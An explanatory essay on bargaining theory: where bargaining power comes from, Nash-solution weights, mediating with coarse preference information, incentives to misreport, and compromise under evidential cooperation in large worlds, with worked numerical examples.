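A party's weight can also come from the procedure. Suppose Ada and Ben are equally patient, with δ = 0.9, and Ada has a 60% chance of making the offer in each round. If she expects 0.6 on average, Ben expects 0.4. She can then keep 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64 when she makes the offer, and he has to give her 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 when he does. Her average is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.6, as she expected. Her weight therefore equals her chance of making the offer, and it is 1 if she makes every offer.

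### A reputation for stubbornness

Patience can also help a party bluff. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) suppose that each party has a small chance of being stubborn, which means it demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A flexible party can then pretend to be stubborn. If Ada and Ben both do this and their demands add up to more than the total, each waits for the other to give in. Levin's (2006) notes of the same title give a short derivation of what happens next.

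Suppose Ada and Ben each demand 0.6, so that whoever gives in gets 0.4. With the same rates of impatience as before, Ada loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a month by waiting, but she gains 0.2 if Ben gives in first. She is indifferent between waiting and giving in only if her expected gain from waiting equals her loss. A flexible Ben therefore has to give in at random times that make the overall rate 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 a month. Ben loses 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 a month by waiting, so Ada's rate has to be 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 a month.

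Ada, the more patient party, is more convincing when she holds out because she gives in at a faster rate. A flexible Ada would probably have given in early, so each month she holds out makes it more likely that she is stubborn. If each party has a 1% chance of being stubborn at the start, Ada would convince Ben after 11.5 months, while he would need 23 months to convince her. But a flexible Ben would give in as soon as he was sure that Ada was stubborn, so a flexible Ada would not give in just before that. Each must therefore become sure that the other is stubborn at the same moment. This is possible only if Ben gives in at the start with 90% probability, which makes holding out even then strong evidence that he is stubborn. A flexible Ada expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, while a flexible Ben expects 0.4.

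Ada can't demand as much as she likes. If she asks for 0.9 and Ben still asks for 0.6, giving in would leave him only 0.1, so he loses just 0.02 a month by waiting, while she loses 0.04. Ada now has to give in at the start with a probability of 90%. Her best safe demand is 2/3. Ben then loses 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.067 a month by waiting, and she loses less than that whenever he demands more than a third. By the same argument, Ben can secure a third.

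Abreu and Gul prove that if there are stubborn types with a wide range of demands, and the chances of stubbornness shrink towards zero in a fixed ratio, the shares approach 2/3 and 1/3, as in Rubinstein's model with short rounds. But in Rubinstein's model, the shares also depend on how quickly the parties reply. If Ada and Ben are equally patient and he takes twice as long as she does to make a counter-offer, she gets two thirds, even if she takes one minute and he takes two. In Abreu and Gul's model, once the parties have made their opening demands, such details make no difference as long as both can make offers often. This makes it more plausible that patience gives a party power outside Rubinstein's procedure.

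A reputation for stubbornness is a separate source of power only when the chance of stubbornness isn't negligible. Suppose Ada and Ben are equally patient and both demand 0.6, but Ada has a 10% chance of being stubborn and Ben has a 1% chance. Ben then gives in at the start 90% of the time. The effect is even stronger if only one party might be stubborn. Abreu and Gul cite Myerson's 1991 result that such a party gets its demand almost at once when offers are frequent, whichever party is more patient.

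Unlike Rubinstein's model, this one can also explain wasteful stand-offs. Suppose both parties are equally patient, are equally likely to be stubborn, and each demand 0.6 of the total. There is then no chance that either gives in at the start. Each flexible party expects only 0.4, so they lose at least a fifth of the total through delay. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the model in laboratory experiments. Their subjects imitated the stubborn types that the experimenters had introduced, and the data fitted the theory qualitatively.

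### Can a bargaining weight explain a deal?

We can always find a weight that fits an efficient deal after seeing it. If Ada gets 73 of 100 units and both fallbacks are 0, her weight was 0.73. If she had got 20 units, it would have been 0.2. We can't then explain her 73 units by saying that she had more bargaining power, because the 73 units are our only evidence of that power. A model that includes a parameter for bargaining strength can have the same problem. Rasmusen derives an equal split from the idea that whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. He can also produce unequal splits by adding such a parameter, but we would still need to know where its value comes from.

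The models above offer a reply, because they derive the weight from facts that we can check before the parties reach a deal.

| What we know before the deal | Ada's weight |
|---|---|
| Delay costs Ada 10% a month and Ben 20% | 0.67 |
| The same, and the talks would collapse after ten months on average | 0.60 |
| They are equally patient, and Ben takes twice as long to make a counter-offer | 0.67 |
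| They are equally patient, and chance picks Ada to make 60% of the offers | 0.60 |

If Ada gets half the units in the first case, the prediction is wrong, and we can't correct it by saying her weight must have been 0.5. We can also test a weight by inferring it from one deal and using it to predict the next, as long as the parties' patience and the procedure stay the same.

Even then, we have to know the parties' utilities. With equal weights and no fallbacks, Ada got 66.7 of 100 units when Ben's utility was the square root of his share. She would get the same with a weight of 2/3 if both utilities were proportional to units. We could distinguish these explanations by changing Ben's fallback, but not by changing the total. If Ben could get 25 units elsewhere after a breakdown, Ada would get 50 units with the unequal weights and 41 with the square-root utility.

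Binmore and colleagues point out a related problem with weights that come from patience. Ada's choices between early and late shares show how she trades off size against delay, but these choices fit more than one pair of utility function and discount rate. If her utility is her share and her rate is 10% a month, we can describe the same choices by squaring her utility and doubling her rate to 20%. She is then as impatient as Ben, so their weights are equal. Ada still gets 2/3, the share a that maximizes a²(1 − a). A weight is therefore meaningful only with a stated utility scale. Weights are still usable, but this is a reason not to compare them between studies that measure utility differently.

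Patience probably also matters less than the model predicts when delay costs very little. In Rubinstein's limit, Ada gets two thirds whether a month's delay costs the parties 10% and 20% or 0.01% and 0.02%. Abreu and Gul object that a marginal feature of the problem then completely determines the outcome, though they admit that their own theory relies on another marginal feature, the slight chance of stubbornness. The prediction seems reasonable for a strike in which both sides lose money every week. It is much less convincing for two people who expect to settle within an afternoon, since the appeal of an equal split, for example, could easily matter more to them than a few minutes' delay. Zwick and Mak note that laboratory tests of Rubinstein's model have reached apparently different conclusions.

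### When different priorities cancel out power

When Ada and Ben divide a single good, every increase in her bargaining weight takes something from him. This need not happen in the two-resource example, where she puts weight p on X and he puts weight p on Y. Suppose p is 0.8 and both fallbacks are 0. If Ada has X and Ben has Y, each has a payoff of 0.8.

Let α be Ada's bargaining weight. A small change in Ada's favour increases the product that the Nash solution maximises if α times her percentage gain is larger than (1 − α) times Ben's percentage loss. Giving Ada a hundredth of Y raises her payoff by 0.002, which is 0.25%, and lowers Ben's by 0.008, which is 1%. This increases the product only if 0.25α is larger than 1 − α, which means α must be above 0.8. By the same calculation, giving Ben some of X increases the product only if α is below 0.2. The deal is therefore the same for every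 weight between 0.2 and 0.8.

For other priorities, giving Ada a little of Y raises her payoff by (1 − p)/p per cent for every 1% that Ben loses. The product therefore increases only if α(1 − p)/p is larger than 1 − α, which means α is larger than p. The solution gives each party its favourite resource for every weight α between 1 − p and p.

When α is larger than p, Ada gets all of X and a fraction (α − p)/(1 − p) of Y. Her payoff is then α, and Ben's is p(1 − α)/(1 − p). The table shows Ada's payoff first.

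| Ada's weight | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.45 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.40 |

Moderate differences in power matter most when the parties want the same things. If Ada's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7, Ben loses 0.2 at p = 0.5 and nothing at p = 0.8. At a weight of 0.9, Ada gets 0.9 in every column, so all the gain from their different priorities goes to Ben, whose payoff is 0.4 at p = 0.8 compared with 0.1 at p = 0.5.

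Different priorities protect Ben much less when the difference in power is extreme. At p = 0.8, he loses 0.4 when Ada's weight rises from 0.8 to 0.9, compared with 0.1 at p = 0.5. Ada gains 0.1 in both cases, but at p = 0.8 she cares so little about Y that she has to take half of it to gain that much. As her weight approaches 1, Ben's payoff falls towards 0 for any p below 1.

The parties' priorities need not mirror each other. Suppose Ada puts weight 0.9 on X and Ben puts 0.7 on it, so both prefer X. By the same calculation, Ada gets X and Ben gets Y for every bargaining weight between 0.7 and 0.9. In general, this range runs from Ben's weight on X to Ada's, so its width is the difference between those two weights. Equal bargaining weights now fall outside the range, so Ben gets some of X as well as all of Y, and the payoffs are 0.64 for Ada and 0.50 for Ben.

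The preliminary draft *Bargaining over Heterogeneous Good with Structural Uncertainty* (Pęski, 2019) reaches the same kind of deal through a contest of stubbornness. Two equally patient parties who know each other's preferences divide a pie that is part chocolate and part vanilla. If they prefer different parts, each gets the part it prefers. If both prefer chocolate, the party with the weaker preference gets a share it values at exactly half the whole pie, and the other gets a share it values at more than half. These results support the Nash solution for two resources even when no arbitrator applies it, but only if the parties have equal power.

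### Bargaining weights as budgets

In 1959, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale connected this kind of solution to a market. Suppose Ada and Ben have budgets equal to their bargaining weights, which they can spend only on X and Y. If prices are set so that each party buys what it likes best within its budget and everything is sold, the resulting division is the Nash solution with those weights.

At p = 0.8 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the prices are 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y. Ada gets the same value per unit spent on either resource, so she is willing to buy all of X for 0.8 and half of Y with her remaining 0.1. Ben gets much more value per unit spent on Y, so he spends his 0.1 on the other half. Ada ends up with 0.9 and Ben with 0.4, as in the table.

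The price of each resource is the rate at which a little more of it raises the logarithm of the product that the Nash solution maximises. This rate is the recipient's weight times their gain per unit, divided by their payoff. For Ada and X, it is 0.9 × 0.8/0.9, or 0.8. For Y, it is 0.2 whether the extra amount goes to Ada or to Ben. At these prices, everything Ada gets costs her weight times her payoff, divided by her payoff, which is exactly her weight.

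The market also helps explain why more power sometimes gains a party nothing. With equal budgets, both prices are 0.5, and each party buys its favourite resource. If Ada's budget rises to 0.7, the price of X rises to 0.7 and the price of Y falls to 0.3. She is the only one buying X, so her extra money only raises its price. Y becomes cheap enough, compared with X, for her to want some of it only when her budget exceeds 0.8. At p = 0.5, by contrast, Ada and Ben compete for both resources, and a budget of 0.7 buys her 70% of the total.

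### Opposed values, indivisible goods and threats

The market matches the Nash solution here only if both fallbacks are 0, the parties can divide the resources freely, and each cares only about its own share. If one of these conditions fails, power can have quite different effects.

Suppose p is still 0.8, but Ben now loses 1 for each unit of Ada's payoff. If each gets their favourite resource, Ben is no better off than with no deal, so the Nash solution gives him part of X as well as Y unless Ada has all the weight. The payoffs are 0.8α for Ada and 1 − α for Ben. Raising Ada's weight from 0.5 to 0.7 now lowers Ben's payoff by 0.2, just as it would if they had the same priorities and he didn't mind her gain.

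If Ben loses only 0.5 for each unit of Ada's payoff, a range of weights still leads to the deal where each gets their favourite resource, but it runs from 0.6 to 0.9. Equal weights fall outside this range, so Ada has to give up some of X, although her own preferences haven't changed. The market doesn't reproduce this because Ben would pay to keep X from Ada even if he had no use for it, and he can't do that by choosing the best goods for himself.

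When Ada and Ben both want a single house, a small difference in power matters much more in a market than in a lottery. The Nash solution is a lottery in which each party's chance of winning equals its bargaining weight, so weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give Ada and Ben almost the same chance. In a market with those weights as budgets and no lottery, Ada gets the house for certain because she can pay slightly more. With equal budgets, no price leaves exactly one buyer, because both can afford the house at 0.5 and neither can afford it at any higher price.

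If X and Y are both indivisible, power may have no effect. Without a lottery, giving each party one resource is the only way to avoid leaving someone with nothing, so the Nash solution gives each its favourite even if Ada's weight is 0.99. With a lottery, the parties get the earlier payoffs on average. When p = 0.8 and Ada's weight is 0.9, Ada gets X and the parties toss a coin for Y. Ben's expected payoff is 0.4, but half the time he gets nothing.

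Threats can also make power affect the deal where the parties' different priorities would otherwise prevent it. Suppose Ada can credibly threaten to leave Ben with −1, rather than 0, if they fail to agree, without lowering her own payoff. At p = 0.8, Ben now gains 1.8 from the deal in which each gets its favourite resource, so a further concession is a smaller fraction of his gain. The range of Ada's weights at which each party gets only its favourite shifts from 0.2–0.8 to 0.10–0.64. At a weight of 0.7, Ada now takes three eighths of Y as well as all of X, which raises her payoff from 0.8 to 0.875 and lowers Ben's from 0.8 to 0.5.

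Such threats may be credible even if the parties can't formally commit to them. In Abreu and Pearce (2007), *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, the parties can act against each other while they bargain, and each has a small chance of being stubborn. As this chance shrinks, the outcome approaches Nash's solution with threats. A party demands its share under that solution and carries out the threat that Nash's theory recommends while it waits for the other to give in. So Ada's ability to hurt Ben would raise her share even if she were no more patient than him and no more likely to be stubborn.

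## Whether a coarse summary of the weaker party's preferences is enough

The calculations so far assume exact knowledge of both parties' utilities. In practice, a mediator often has only a coarse summary, which describes preferences without exact values. It might be a ranking, a group average or notes from a short interview. This is especially likely for the weaker party (the one with the smaller bargaining weight), who may lack the time or staff to work out precise trade-offs.

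There is a plausible and valid argument that a coarse summary of the weaker party's preferences is enough, but each of its premises is sometimes false. The argument is that most of the gains from agreement come from large differences in priority, which a short interview reveals. The details it misses are small, so getting them wrong does little harm. If the weaker party answers truthfully and the stronger party doesn't use the answers against it, the mediator can find a deal almost as good as the one she would choose with full information.

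### What a ranking can settle

Suppose a mediator knows only that Ada prefers X and Ben prefers Y, and that neither gets anything without a deal. She gives each their favourite resource. In the two-resource example, this allocation is the Nash solution for every bargaining weight between 1 − p and p. At p = 0.8, it gives each party 0.8, compared with 0.5 from an equal split. Shapley's result about rankings doesn't rule this out, because the mediator also knows what the parties are dividing.

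Her mistakes also tend to do little harm. At p = 0.8, Ben is probably sure which resource he prefers. At p = 0.52, he might well name the wrong one, but X is worth 0.48 to him and Y is worth 0.52, so he loses only 0.04 if he gets X instead.

Outside the range from 1 − p to p, the split of Y depends on p. If Ada's bargaining weight is 0.9, the Nash solution gives her all of X and either half of Y (if p = 0.8) or three quarters of Y (if p = 0.6). A mediator who guesses 0.6 when p is actually 0.8 gives Ada a payoff of 0.95 and Ben 0.2, instead of 0.9 and 0.4. The deal is still on the frontier, but the mistake halves Ben's payoff.

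However, the number the mediator needs here describes Ada's preferences, not Ben's. Suppose Ada puts weight a on X and Ben puts weight b on Y. If Ada holds all of X and a fraction y of Y, her payoff is a + (1 − a)y and Ben's is b(1 − y). Changing b only rescales Ben's payoff, which doesn't affect the Nash solution. If Ada's bargaining weight is α, the solution is y = (α − a)/(1 − a). So if Ada has at least half the bargaining weight, the mediator needs to know exactly how much Ada prefers X, but only that Ben prefers Y. This is the best case for a coarse summary of the weaker party's preferences.

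Whether a coarse summary of Ben's preferences is enough depends on two conditions, one of which is that he has no fallback. If he could get 0.2 without a deal, with a = 0.8 and α = 0.9, Ada's share of Y would vary modestly with b, from 0.275 when b = 0.8 to 0.20 when b = 0.6.

The other condition, that Ada and Ben prefer different things, matters more. In the earlier case, Ada puts weight 0.9 on X and Ben puts 0.7 on it. Both rank X first, so the mediator can't tell from their rankings alone that there is anything to trade. If Ada's bargaining weight is 0.6, the Nash solution gives Ben all of Y and a seventh of X, for payoffs of 0.77 to Ada and 0.40 to Ben. If the mediator thought Ben's weight on X was 0.6, she would give Ada all of X and leave Ben with only Y, which is worth 0.30 to him.

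### Summaries that mislead

Suppose X is water and Y is farmland, and Ben gets nothing of value unless he has at least 0.6 of the water. Once he has that much, his weights are 0.2 on water and 0.8 on land, as before. "Ben cares mostly about land" then accurately describes how he would trade when he has plenty of water. But if the mediator relies on it and gives all the water to Ada, Ben's payoff is 0. Splitting both resources equally also leaves him with 0. With equal bargaining weights and no lotteries, the Nash solution gives him 0.6 of the water and all the land, for payoffs of 0.32 for Ada and 0.92 for Ben.

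The mediator could have avoided this mistake by asking Ben whether there was anything he couldn't do without. His answer would have been as coarse as the ranking but far more useful. Many summaries are probably inadequate because they record the wrong information, and making them more precise would not help.

Averages can also mislead by hiding disagreement within the weaker party. Suppose Ben now stands for a village of 100 people who use everything in common. They might all put equal weight on X and Y, or half might put 0.9 on X and the other half 0.9 on Y. The average weight on each is 0.5 in both cases. If Ada puts 0.8 on X and has a bargaining weight of 0.6, the Nash solution for the average villager gives her X and the village Y. Every villager then gets a utility of 0.5 if they all have the same preferences, but if they are split, those who favor Y get 0.9 and those who favor X get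 0.1.

The problem is worse when the two factions want opposite things. If a new road is worth 1 to half the villagers and −1 to the rest, the average is 0, and the mediator may conclude that the village doesn't care about the road. She might then let Ada decide in return for some small favour. Whatever Ada chooses, fifty people will lose, and nobody will have considered moving the road or compensating them. Reporting how much the villagers differ, as well as their average, would prevent this.

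Rankings become less informative as the number of issues grows. Suppose Ada and Ben have to settle ten issues, and each issue goes entirely to one of them. Ada puts a weight of about 0.1 on every issue but cares slightly more about one of them. Ben puts 0.91 on that same issue and 0.01 on each of the other nine. The mediator learns only that both rank it first. Because Ada is the stronger party, the mediator gives her that issue and four others, and gives Ben the remaining five. Ada gets about 0.5 and Ben gets 0.05. If Ben had won his one important issue and Ada the other nine, Ben would have got 0.91 and Ada about 0.9.

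An efficient deal gives Ada the issues on which her weight is largest relative to Ben's. A ranking only compares one party's issues with each other, so it can't show which issues those are. Here too, Ben could have supplied the missing fact in one sentence, by saying that one issue mattered far more to him than all the others together.

### Reasons to mislead

So far, everyone has told the truth. Now suppose the mediator applies the Nash rule to whatever weights the parties state. Ada's bargaining weight is 0.7, both parties' true p is 0.8, and Ben reports his honestly. The table shows what happens if Ada pretends to care less about X, and therefore more about Y, than she does.

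| Ada's stated weight on X | What Ada gets | True payoffs (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the truth) | All of X | 0.80, 0.80 |
| 0.5 | All of X, 40% of Y | 0.88, 0.48 |
| 0.21 | All of X, 62% of Y | 0.92, 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 87.5% of Y | 0.18, 0.30 |

Ada gains by exaggerating her interest in Y, but only up to a point. Ben gives X a weight of 0.2. If Ada claims to give it a lower weight, the mediator concludes that Ben should have X, and Ada loses the resource she really wants.

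How low a weight on X she dares to state depends on what she knows about Ben. If she knows only that he prefers Y, she can be sure his weight on X is below 0.5, so stating 0.5 is safe but going much lower is a gamble. If she knows his exact weight, she can safely state 0.21. Ben gets 0.48 when she has only the vaguer summary, compared with 0.30 when she has the exact one. If their bargaining weights were equal, stating 0.5 would gain her nothing. A coarse summary may therefore be better for the weaker party than a precise one when the stronger party can see it and lie.

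Ben has a reason to lie too. If Ada is honest and Ben claims to put 0.79 on X, almost as much as she does, the mediator gives him all of Y and about 11% of X. His payoff rises to 0.82, while Ada's falls to 0.71. So we can't assume that even a simple ranking is truthful.

Ben takes a risk if Ada hears his answer to the question that would have revealed his need for water. If she can make a final offer and knows his minimum, she can offer him 0.6 of the water and hardly any land. A mediator who keeps his answer private can use it to avoid a useless deal without giving Ada this advantage. Experiments can test whether people actually exploit such knowledge.

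### What private information costs

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no bargaining procedure can remove the reasons for lying without some other loss. Their theorem concerns a seller who privately knows what a good costs her and a buyer who privately knows what it is worth to him. If the possible costs and values overlap, both parties are free to walk away, and nobody outside puts in money, then no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the good is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

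In the standard case, the cost c and the value v are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the parties traded whenever v exceeded c, their total gain would average 1/6. Suppose a buyer whose value is 0.51 behaves as if it were 0.50. Whenever he trades, he gets 0.01 more than a buyer whose value really is 0.50. To keep buyers honest, a procedure must therefore let the buyer's expected payoff rise with v at a rate equal to his chance of trading.

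If trade happens whenever v exceeds c, the buyer's chance of trading is v, and the buyer's expected payoff has to be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values. By the same reasoning, the seller's expected payoff must average at least 1/6. Honest reporting by both sides would therefore require a total expected payoff of at least 1/3, twice the 1/6 that the trades produce.

The best feasible procedure makes the parties trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The gains then average 9/64, exactly enough to give each party the average payoff of 9/128 needed to keep it honest. The parties get 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gains, because the missed trades are the least valuable.

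The buyer and seller can reach this result with sealed bids. Each writes down a price, and they trade halfway between the two prices if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a buyer with a value of 0.9 bids 0.68 and a seller with a cost of 0.1 bids 0.32, so they trade at 0.50. But a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 bids 0.52, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have been worth 0.2 to them together.

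The loss depends on what the parties might be hiding. Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, give an example in which Alice may sell Bob a rug. It is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8 to her, and 2 or 10 to him. They should trade unless it is worth 8 to her and 2 to him, and their combined gains from doing so average 3.5. Suppose the price is 5 when the rug is worth 0 to Alice and 10 to Bob, 2 when it is worth 0 and 2, and 8 when it is worth 8 and 10. If the rug is worth 10 to Bob, he gains 5 or 2 by being honest, an average of 3.5, but 8 or nothing by pretending it is worth 2, an average of 4.

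The procedure has to penalize low claims to give Alice and Bob a reason to be honest. In the best procedure, they trade with a probability of only 5/6 when the gain is 2. The theorem rules out a perfect procedure, but the loss can be small. Here the average gain falls to 3.33, about 95% of what was possible.

### Deals with many issues

If Alice has four rugs to sell instead of one, the loss can disappear. Jackson and colleagues suppose that each of the four combinations of values occurs exactly once, in an order neither party knows. Alice knows that she values two rugs at 0 and two at 8, and Bob knows which two he values at 2 and which two at 10. Alice should sell Bob three of the rugs, which are worth a total of 8 to her and 22 to him. Both therefore know that they can share a gain of 14, though neither knows which three rugs should be sold.

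If Alice and Bob negotiate over each rug separately, no equilibrium is efficient. For efficiency, Alice would have to charge no more than 2 for each of the two rugs she values at 0, since Bob values one of them at only 2. She does better by asking for more, selling him the one he values at 10, and lowering the price of the other later, but this delay wastes some of the gain from trade.

If they can make offers for packages, all equilibria are efficient. Alice can offer the two rugs she doesn't want, plus whichever of the other two Bob chooses, for a total of 15. Bob picks the one he values at 10, and each of them gains 7. With alternating offers, whoever goes first gets slightly more than half. Alice never has to find out Bob's value for any particular rug, because his choice reveals what she needs to know. Since both know the total, misrepresenting their values would only reduce the amount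 they have to share.

Ben doesn't have to summarize his preferences for Ada if she can offer him a menu of packages that are equally good for her. But this works only if she knows roughly how much there is to gain, which she probably does when there are many independent issues. If values are drawn separately for each rug, the total gain typically varies by 110% of its average when there is one rug, but by only 11% when there are a hundred.

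This requires a party's values for different issues to be independent. If Ben is short of money, that may affect how he values every issue, and adding more issues won't make the total any clearer. Even slight uncertainty about the total also creates a problem, because it allows equilibria in which one party draws extreme conclusions from an unexpected offer. Jackson and colleagues exclude these equilibria by assuming that the parties make occasional small mistakes, so an odd offer need not mean anything.

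They suggest their theory may help explain why strikes are rare, even though unions and employers are each uncertain how much the other values pensions, sick leave and many other things. According to figures they cite from John Kennan, strikes in the United States took up no more than 0.5% of working days in any year from 1948 to 2005. This fits the theory, but a simpler explanation is also possible: the two sides have negotiated many times and know each other well.

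In four-rug problems, a mediator can also design a coarse summary that encourages both parties to report truthfully. The mediator fixes the price at 15 and asks Alice to label exactly two rugs as worth 0 and two as worth 8. Bob labels two as worth 2 and two as worth 10. Alice can't claim that every rug is valuable to her, and if she mislabels one, she risks selling a rug she wants instead of one she doesn't. In everyday negotiations, a mediator could similarly let each party mark only three of its ten demands as important. It is hard to know how many to allow, though, since a party may really have five important demands, or only one.

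### Working from partial knowledge

A mediator can refine the summary she starts with. Sarabando, Dias and Vetschera, in *Mediation with incomplete information*, describe how she can narrow down the weights that each party puts on the issues. She asks the parties to compare possible deals and infers more comparisons from their offers, and each comparison rules out some weights. If Ben opens with one package and later retreats to another, he presumably prefers the first. If he has accepted a tentative compromise, he presumably prefers it to Ada's earlier offers.

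Suppose Ben would rather have 0.6 of Y than all of X. His weight b on Y must then satisfy 0.6b > 1 − b, so it is above 0.625. If he would rather have all of X than 0.2 of Y, b is below 0.833. The parties have provisionally agreed to split both resources equally, which is worth 0.5 to Ben. The mediator can be certain that he would do better with Y alone, which is worth more than 0.625 to him. But to know whether he would give up 0.3 of X for another 0.1 of Y, she has to ask again, because that trade helps him only if b is above 0.75.

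This approach makes good use of limited information because it distinguishes deals that are certainly better for both sides from deals that only might be. But the parties may distort their answers, as Sarabando and colleagues acknowledge. An opening offer may also be a bluff, and if a party's choices are inconsistent, no set of weights will fit them all.

Sarabando and colleagues' method can work without knowing how a party values different amounts of the same thing, as long as each extra unit is worth no more than the last. They suggest checking this assumption with simple questions. Ben's need for at least 0.6 of the water violates it, because the unit that takes him over the minimum is worth far more than those before it.

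Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information with the Help of Delay*, consider a mediator who does not know how likely different costs and values are. They require a rule under which honesty is best whatever the other party reports, the parties trade whenever there is a gain, and nobody would do better by walking away. They also require that some reports lead to immediate agreement and that the timing depend only on the size of the gain. When the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v lie between 0 and 1, exactly one rule meets these conditions. It sets the price halfway between c and v and delays the trade until the deal is worth a fraction v − c of its original value.

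If the seller's cost is 0.2 and the buyer's value is 0.8, they trade at 0.5 after delay has reduced the gains from trade by 40%. Each gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the buyer claimed a value of only 0.6, he would pay 0.4 but would have to wait until only 40% of the gains were left, so his payoff would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Overstating his value doesn't help either. If he claimed 0.9, they would trade sooner but at a higher price, leaving him with 0.175.

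Delay makes honesty worthwhile, but it reduces the gains from a deal. In the standard case, where c and v are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the rule achieves only half of the possible gains. A much simpler procedure, in which the mediator sets a price of 0.5 and asks both parties whether they accept it, does better and gives neither party a reason to lie.

| Procedure in the standard case | Share of possible gains |
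|---|---|
| Best feasible procedure, designed for known probabilities | 84% |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | 75% |
| Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's rule | 50% |

So a single yes or no from each party can secure three quarters of the gains, which supports the case for coarse information. But the mediator needs to know enough to choose a sensible price. If all costs and values were between 0.6 and 1, every seller would refuse a price of 0.5. Even with Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's rule, the mediator needs some prior knowledge, because the length of the delay depends on the largest possible gain.

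They also show that the parties can reach the same result by making offers, without a mediator to enforce the delay. The seller with a cost of 0.2 waits until 80% of the value is left before making her first offer, and the buyer with a value of 0.8 makes his counter-offer when 60% is left. Once her offer has revealed her cost, he would rather trade at once on the same terms, but he waits because she would take an early offer as a sign that he was willing to give up the whole gain. This is a consistent equilibrium, but two people would find it hard to keep waiting when they would both be better off if they stopped.

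### Compromise with agents one can never meet

In the extreme case, the parties can't ask each other anything. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that agents in parts of the universe too far apart to affect each other could still benefit from a compromise. The argument starts with two copies of the same program playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If one copy cooperates, that is strong evidence the other does too. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one would expect to be true if one took it, therefore recommends cooperating.

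Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies this reasoning to distant civilisations. Taking their inhabitants' values into account makes it more likely that similar agents among them take ours into account. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the choice of compromise as a bargaining problem. Similar agents make no offers but still have to settle on the same terms, and Treutlein argues that the Nash solution could be a natural one for them to agree on.

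His model has many agents of several types, and each type has its own values. Every agent has beliefs about how common the types are. Because there are so many others, what an agent does with its own resources hardly affects its own payoff. Its decision matters mainly as evidence of what the others do.

Suppose there are two types, and each agent believes that any other agent has a probability q of being the other type. An agent can spend its resources on its own type's values or on the other's, and what it achieves for either is the square root of what it spends. If everyone spends everything on their own values, each agent's expected payoff is proportional to 1 − q. If everyone spends a fraction s on the other type, it is proportional to

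(1 − q)√(1 − s) + q√s

The Nash solution maximizes this. The best s is q²/((1 − q)² + q²), and the payoff is √((1 − q)² + q²). At q = 0.5, agents spend half their resources on each type and gain 41% compared with no compromise. At q = 0.25, they spend only a tenth on the other type and gain 5%. When agents think the other type is rarer, they expect help from fewer agents, and each of those agents gives less. Treutlein credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease".

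The gains fall more slowly when returns are logarithmic, because the last few units an agent spends on its own values then achieve very little. The table shows the gains implied by Treutlein's formulas.

| Belief that another agent is the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, 100 units each | Logarithmic, a billion units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
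| 0.1 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

The gains are largest when both types seem equally likely, so being unsure of another agent's type doesn't in itself reduce them. Having only a vague idea of what the other type wants is more damaging. Suppose q is 0.5 and returns follow a square root. If agents understand each other so poorly that their help achieves only half as much, the gain falls from 41% to 12%, because the effect is the same as halving q in the second part of the formula.

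Treutlein also assumes that the agents all know which types exist and that their beliefs come from the same prior probabilities. He warns that relaxing this assumption could reduce the gains further or invalidate the analysis completely. He also shows that the Nash solution can be unstable, because some agents may do better by compromising only with each other.

Real agents would differ in how much they can do for each other. *Asymmetric ECL*, by Finnveden, gives an example in which Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can send Alice any amount he likes. Neither sees what the other does before choosing, but each thinks that following the deal makes it 50 percentage points more likely that the other does too. If Bob sends $2.33, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × 2.33 − 1, or about $0.17, and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 2.33, also about $0.17. Any amount between $2 and $2.50 would leave both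 better off in expectation.

In a large universe, following a deal is also evidence about agents who share one's own values, and their sacrifices count as a cost. Finnveden supposes that many agents who want paperclips can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while many who want staples pay $6 for either. The paperclip agents can therefore make six staples for each paperclip they give up, and the staple agents can make one paperclip for each staple. Each agent thinks that following the deal makes others of its own kind 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, and those of the other kind 10 points more likely. If one side can adjust how much it gives, a deal that benefits both exists when

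(0.1 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2) × 6 × 1 > 1

The left-hand side is 1.5, so they can compromise. Only the ratio of the two influences matters, so the result would be the same if all the percentages were ten times smaller. But if following the deal made an agent's own kind 30 points more likely to follow it, the left-hand side would be 0.67 and there would be no deal.

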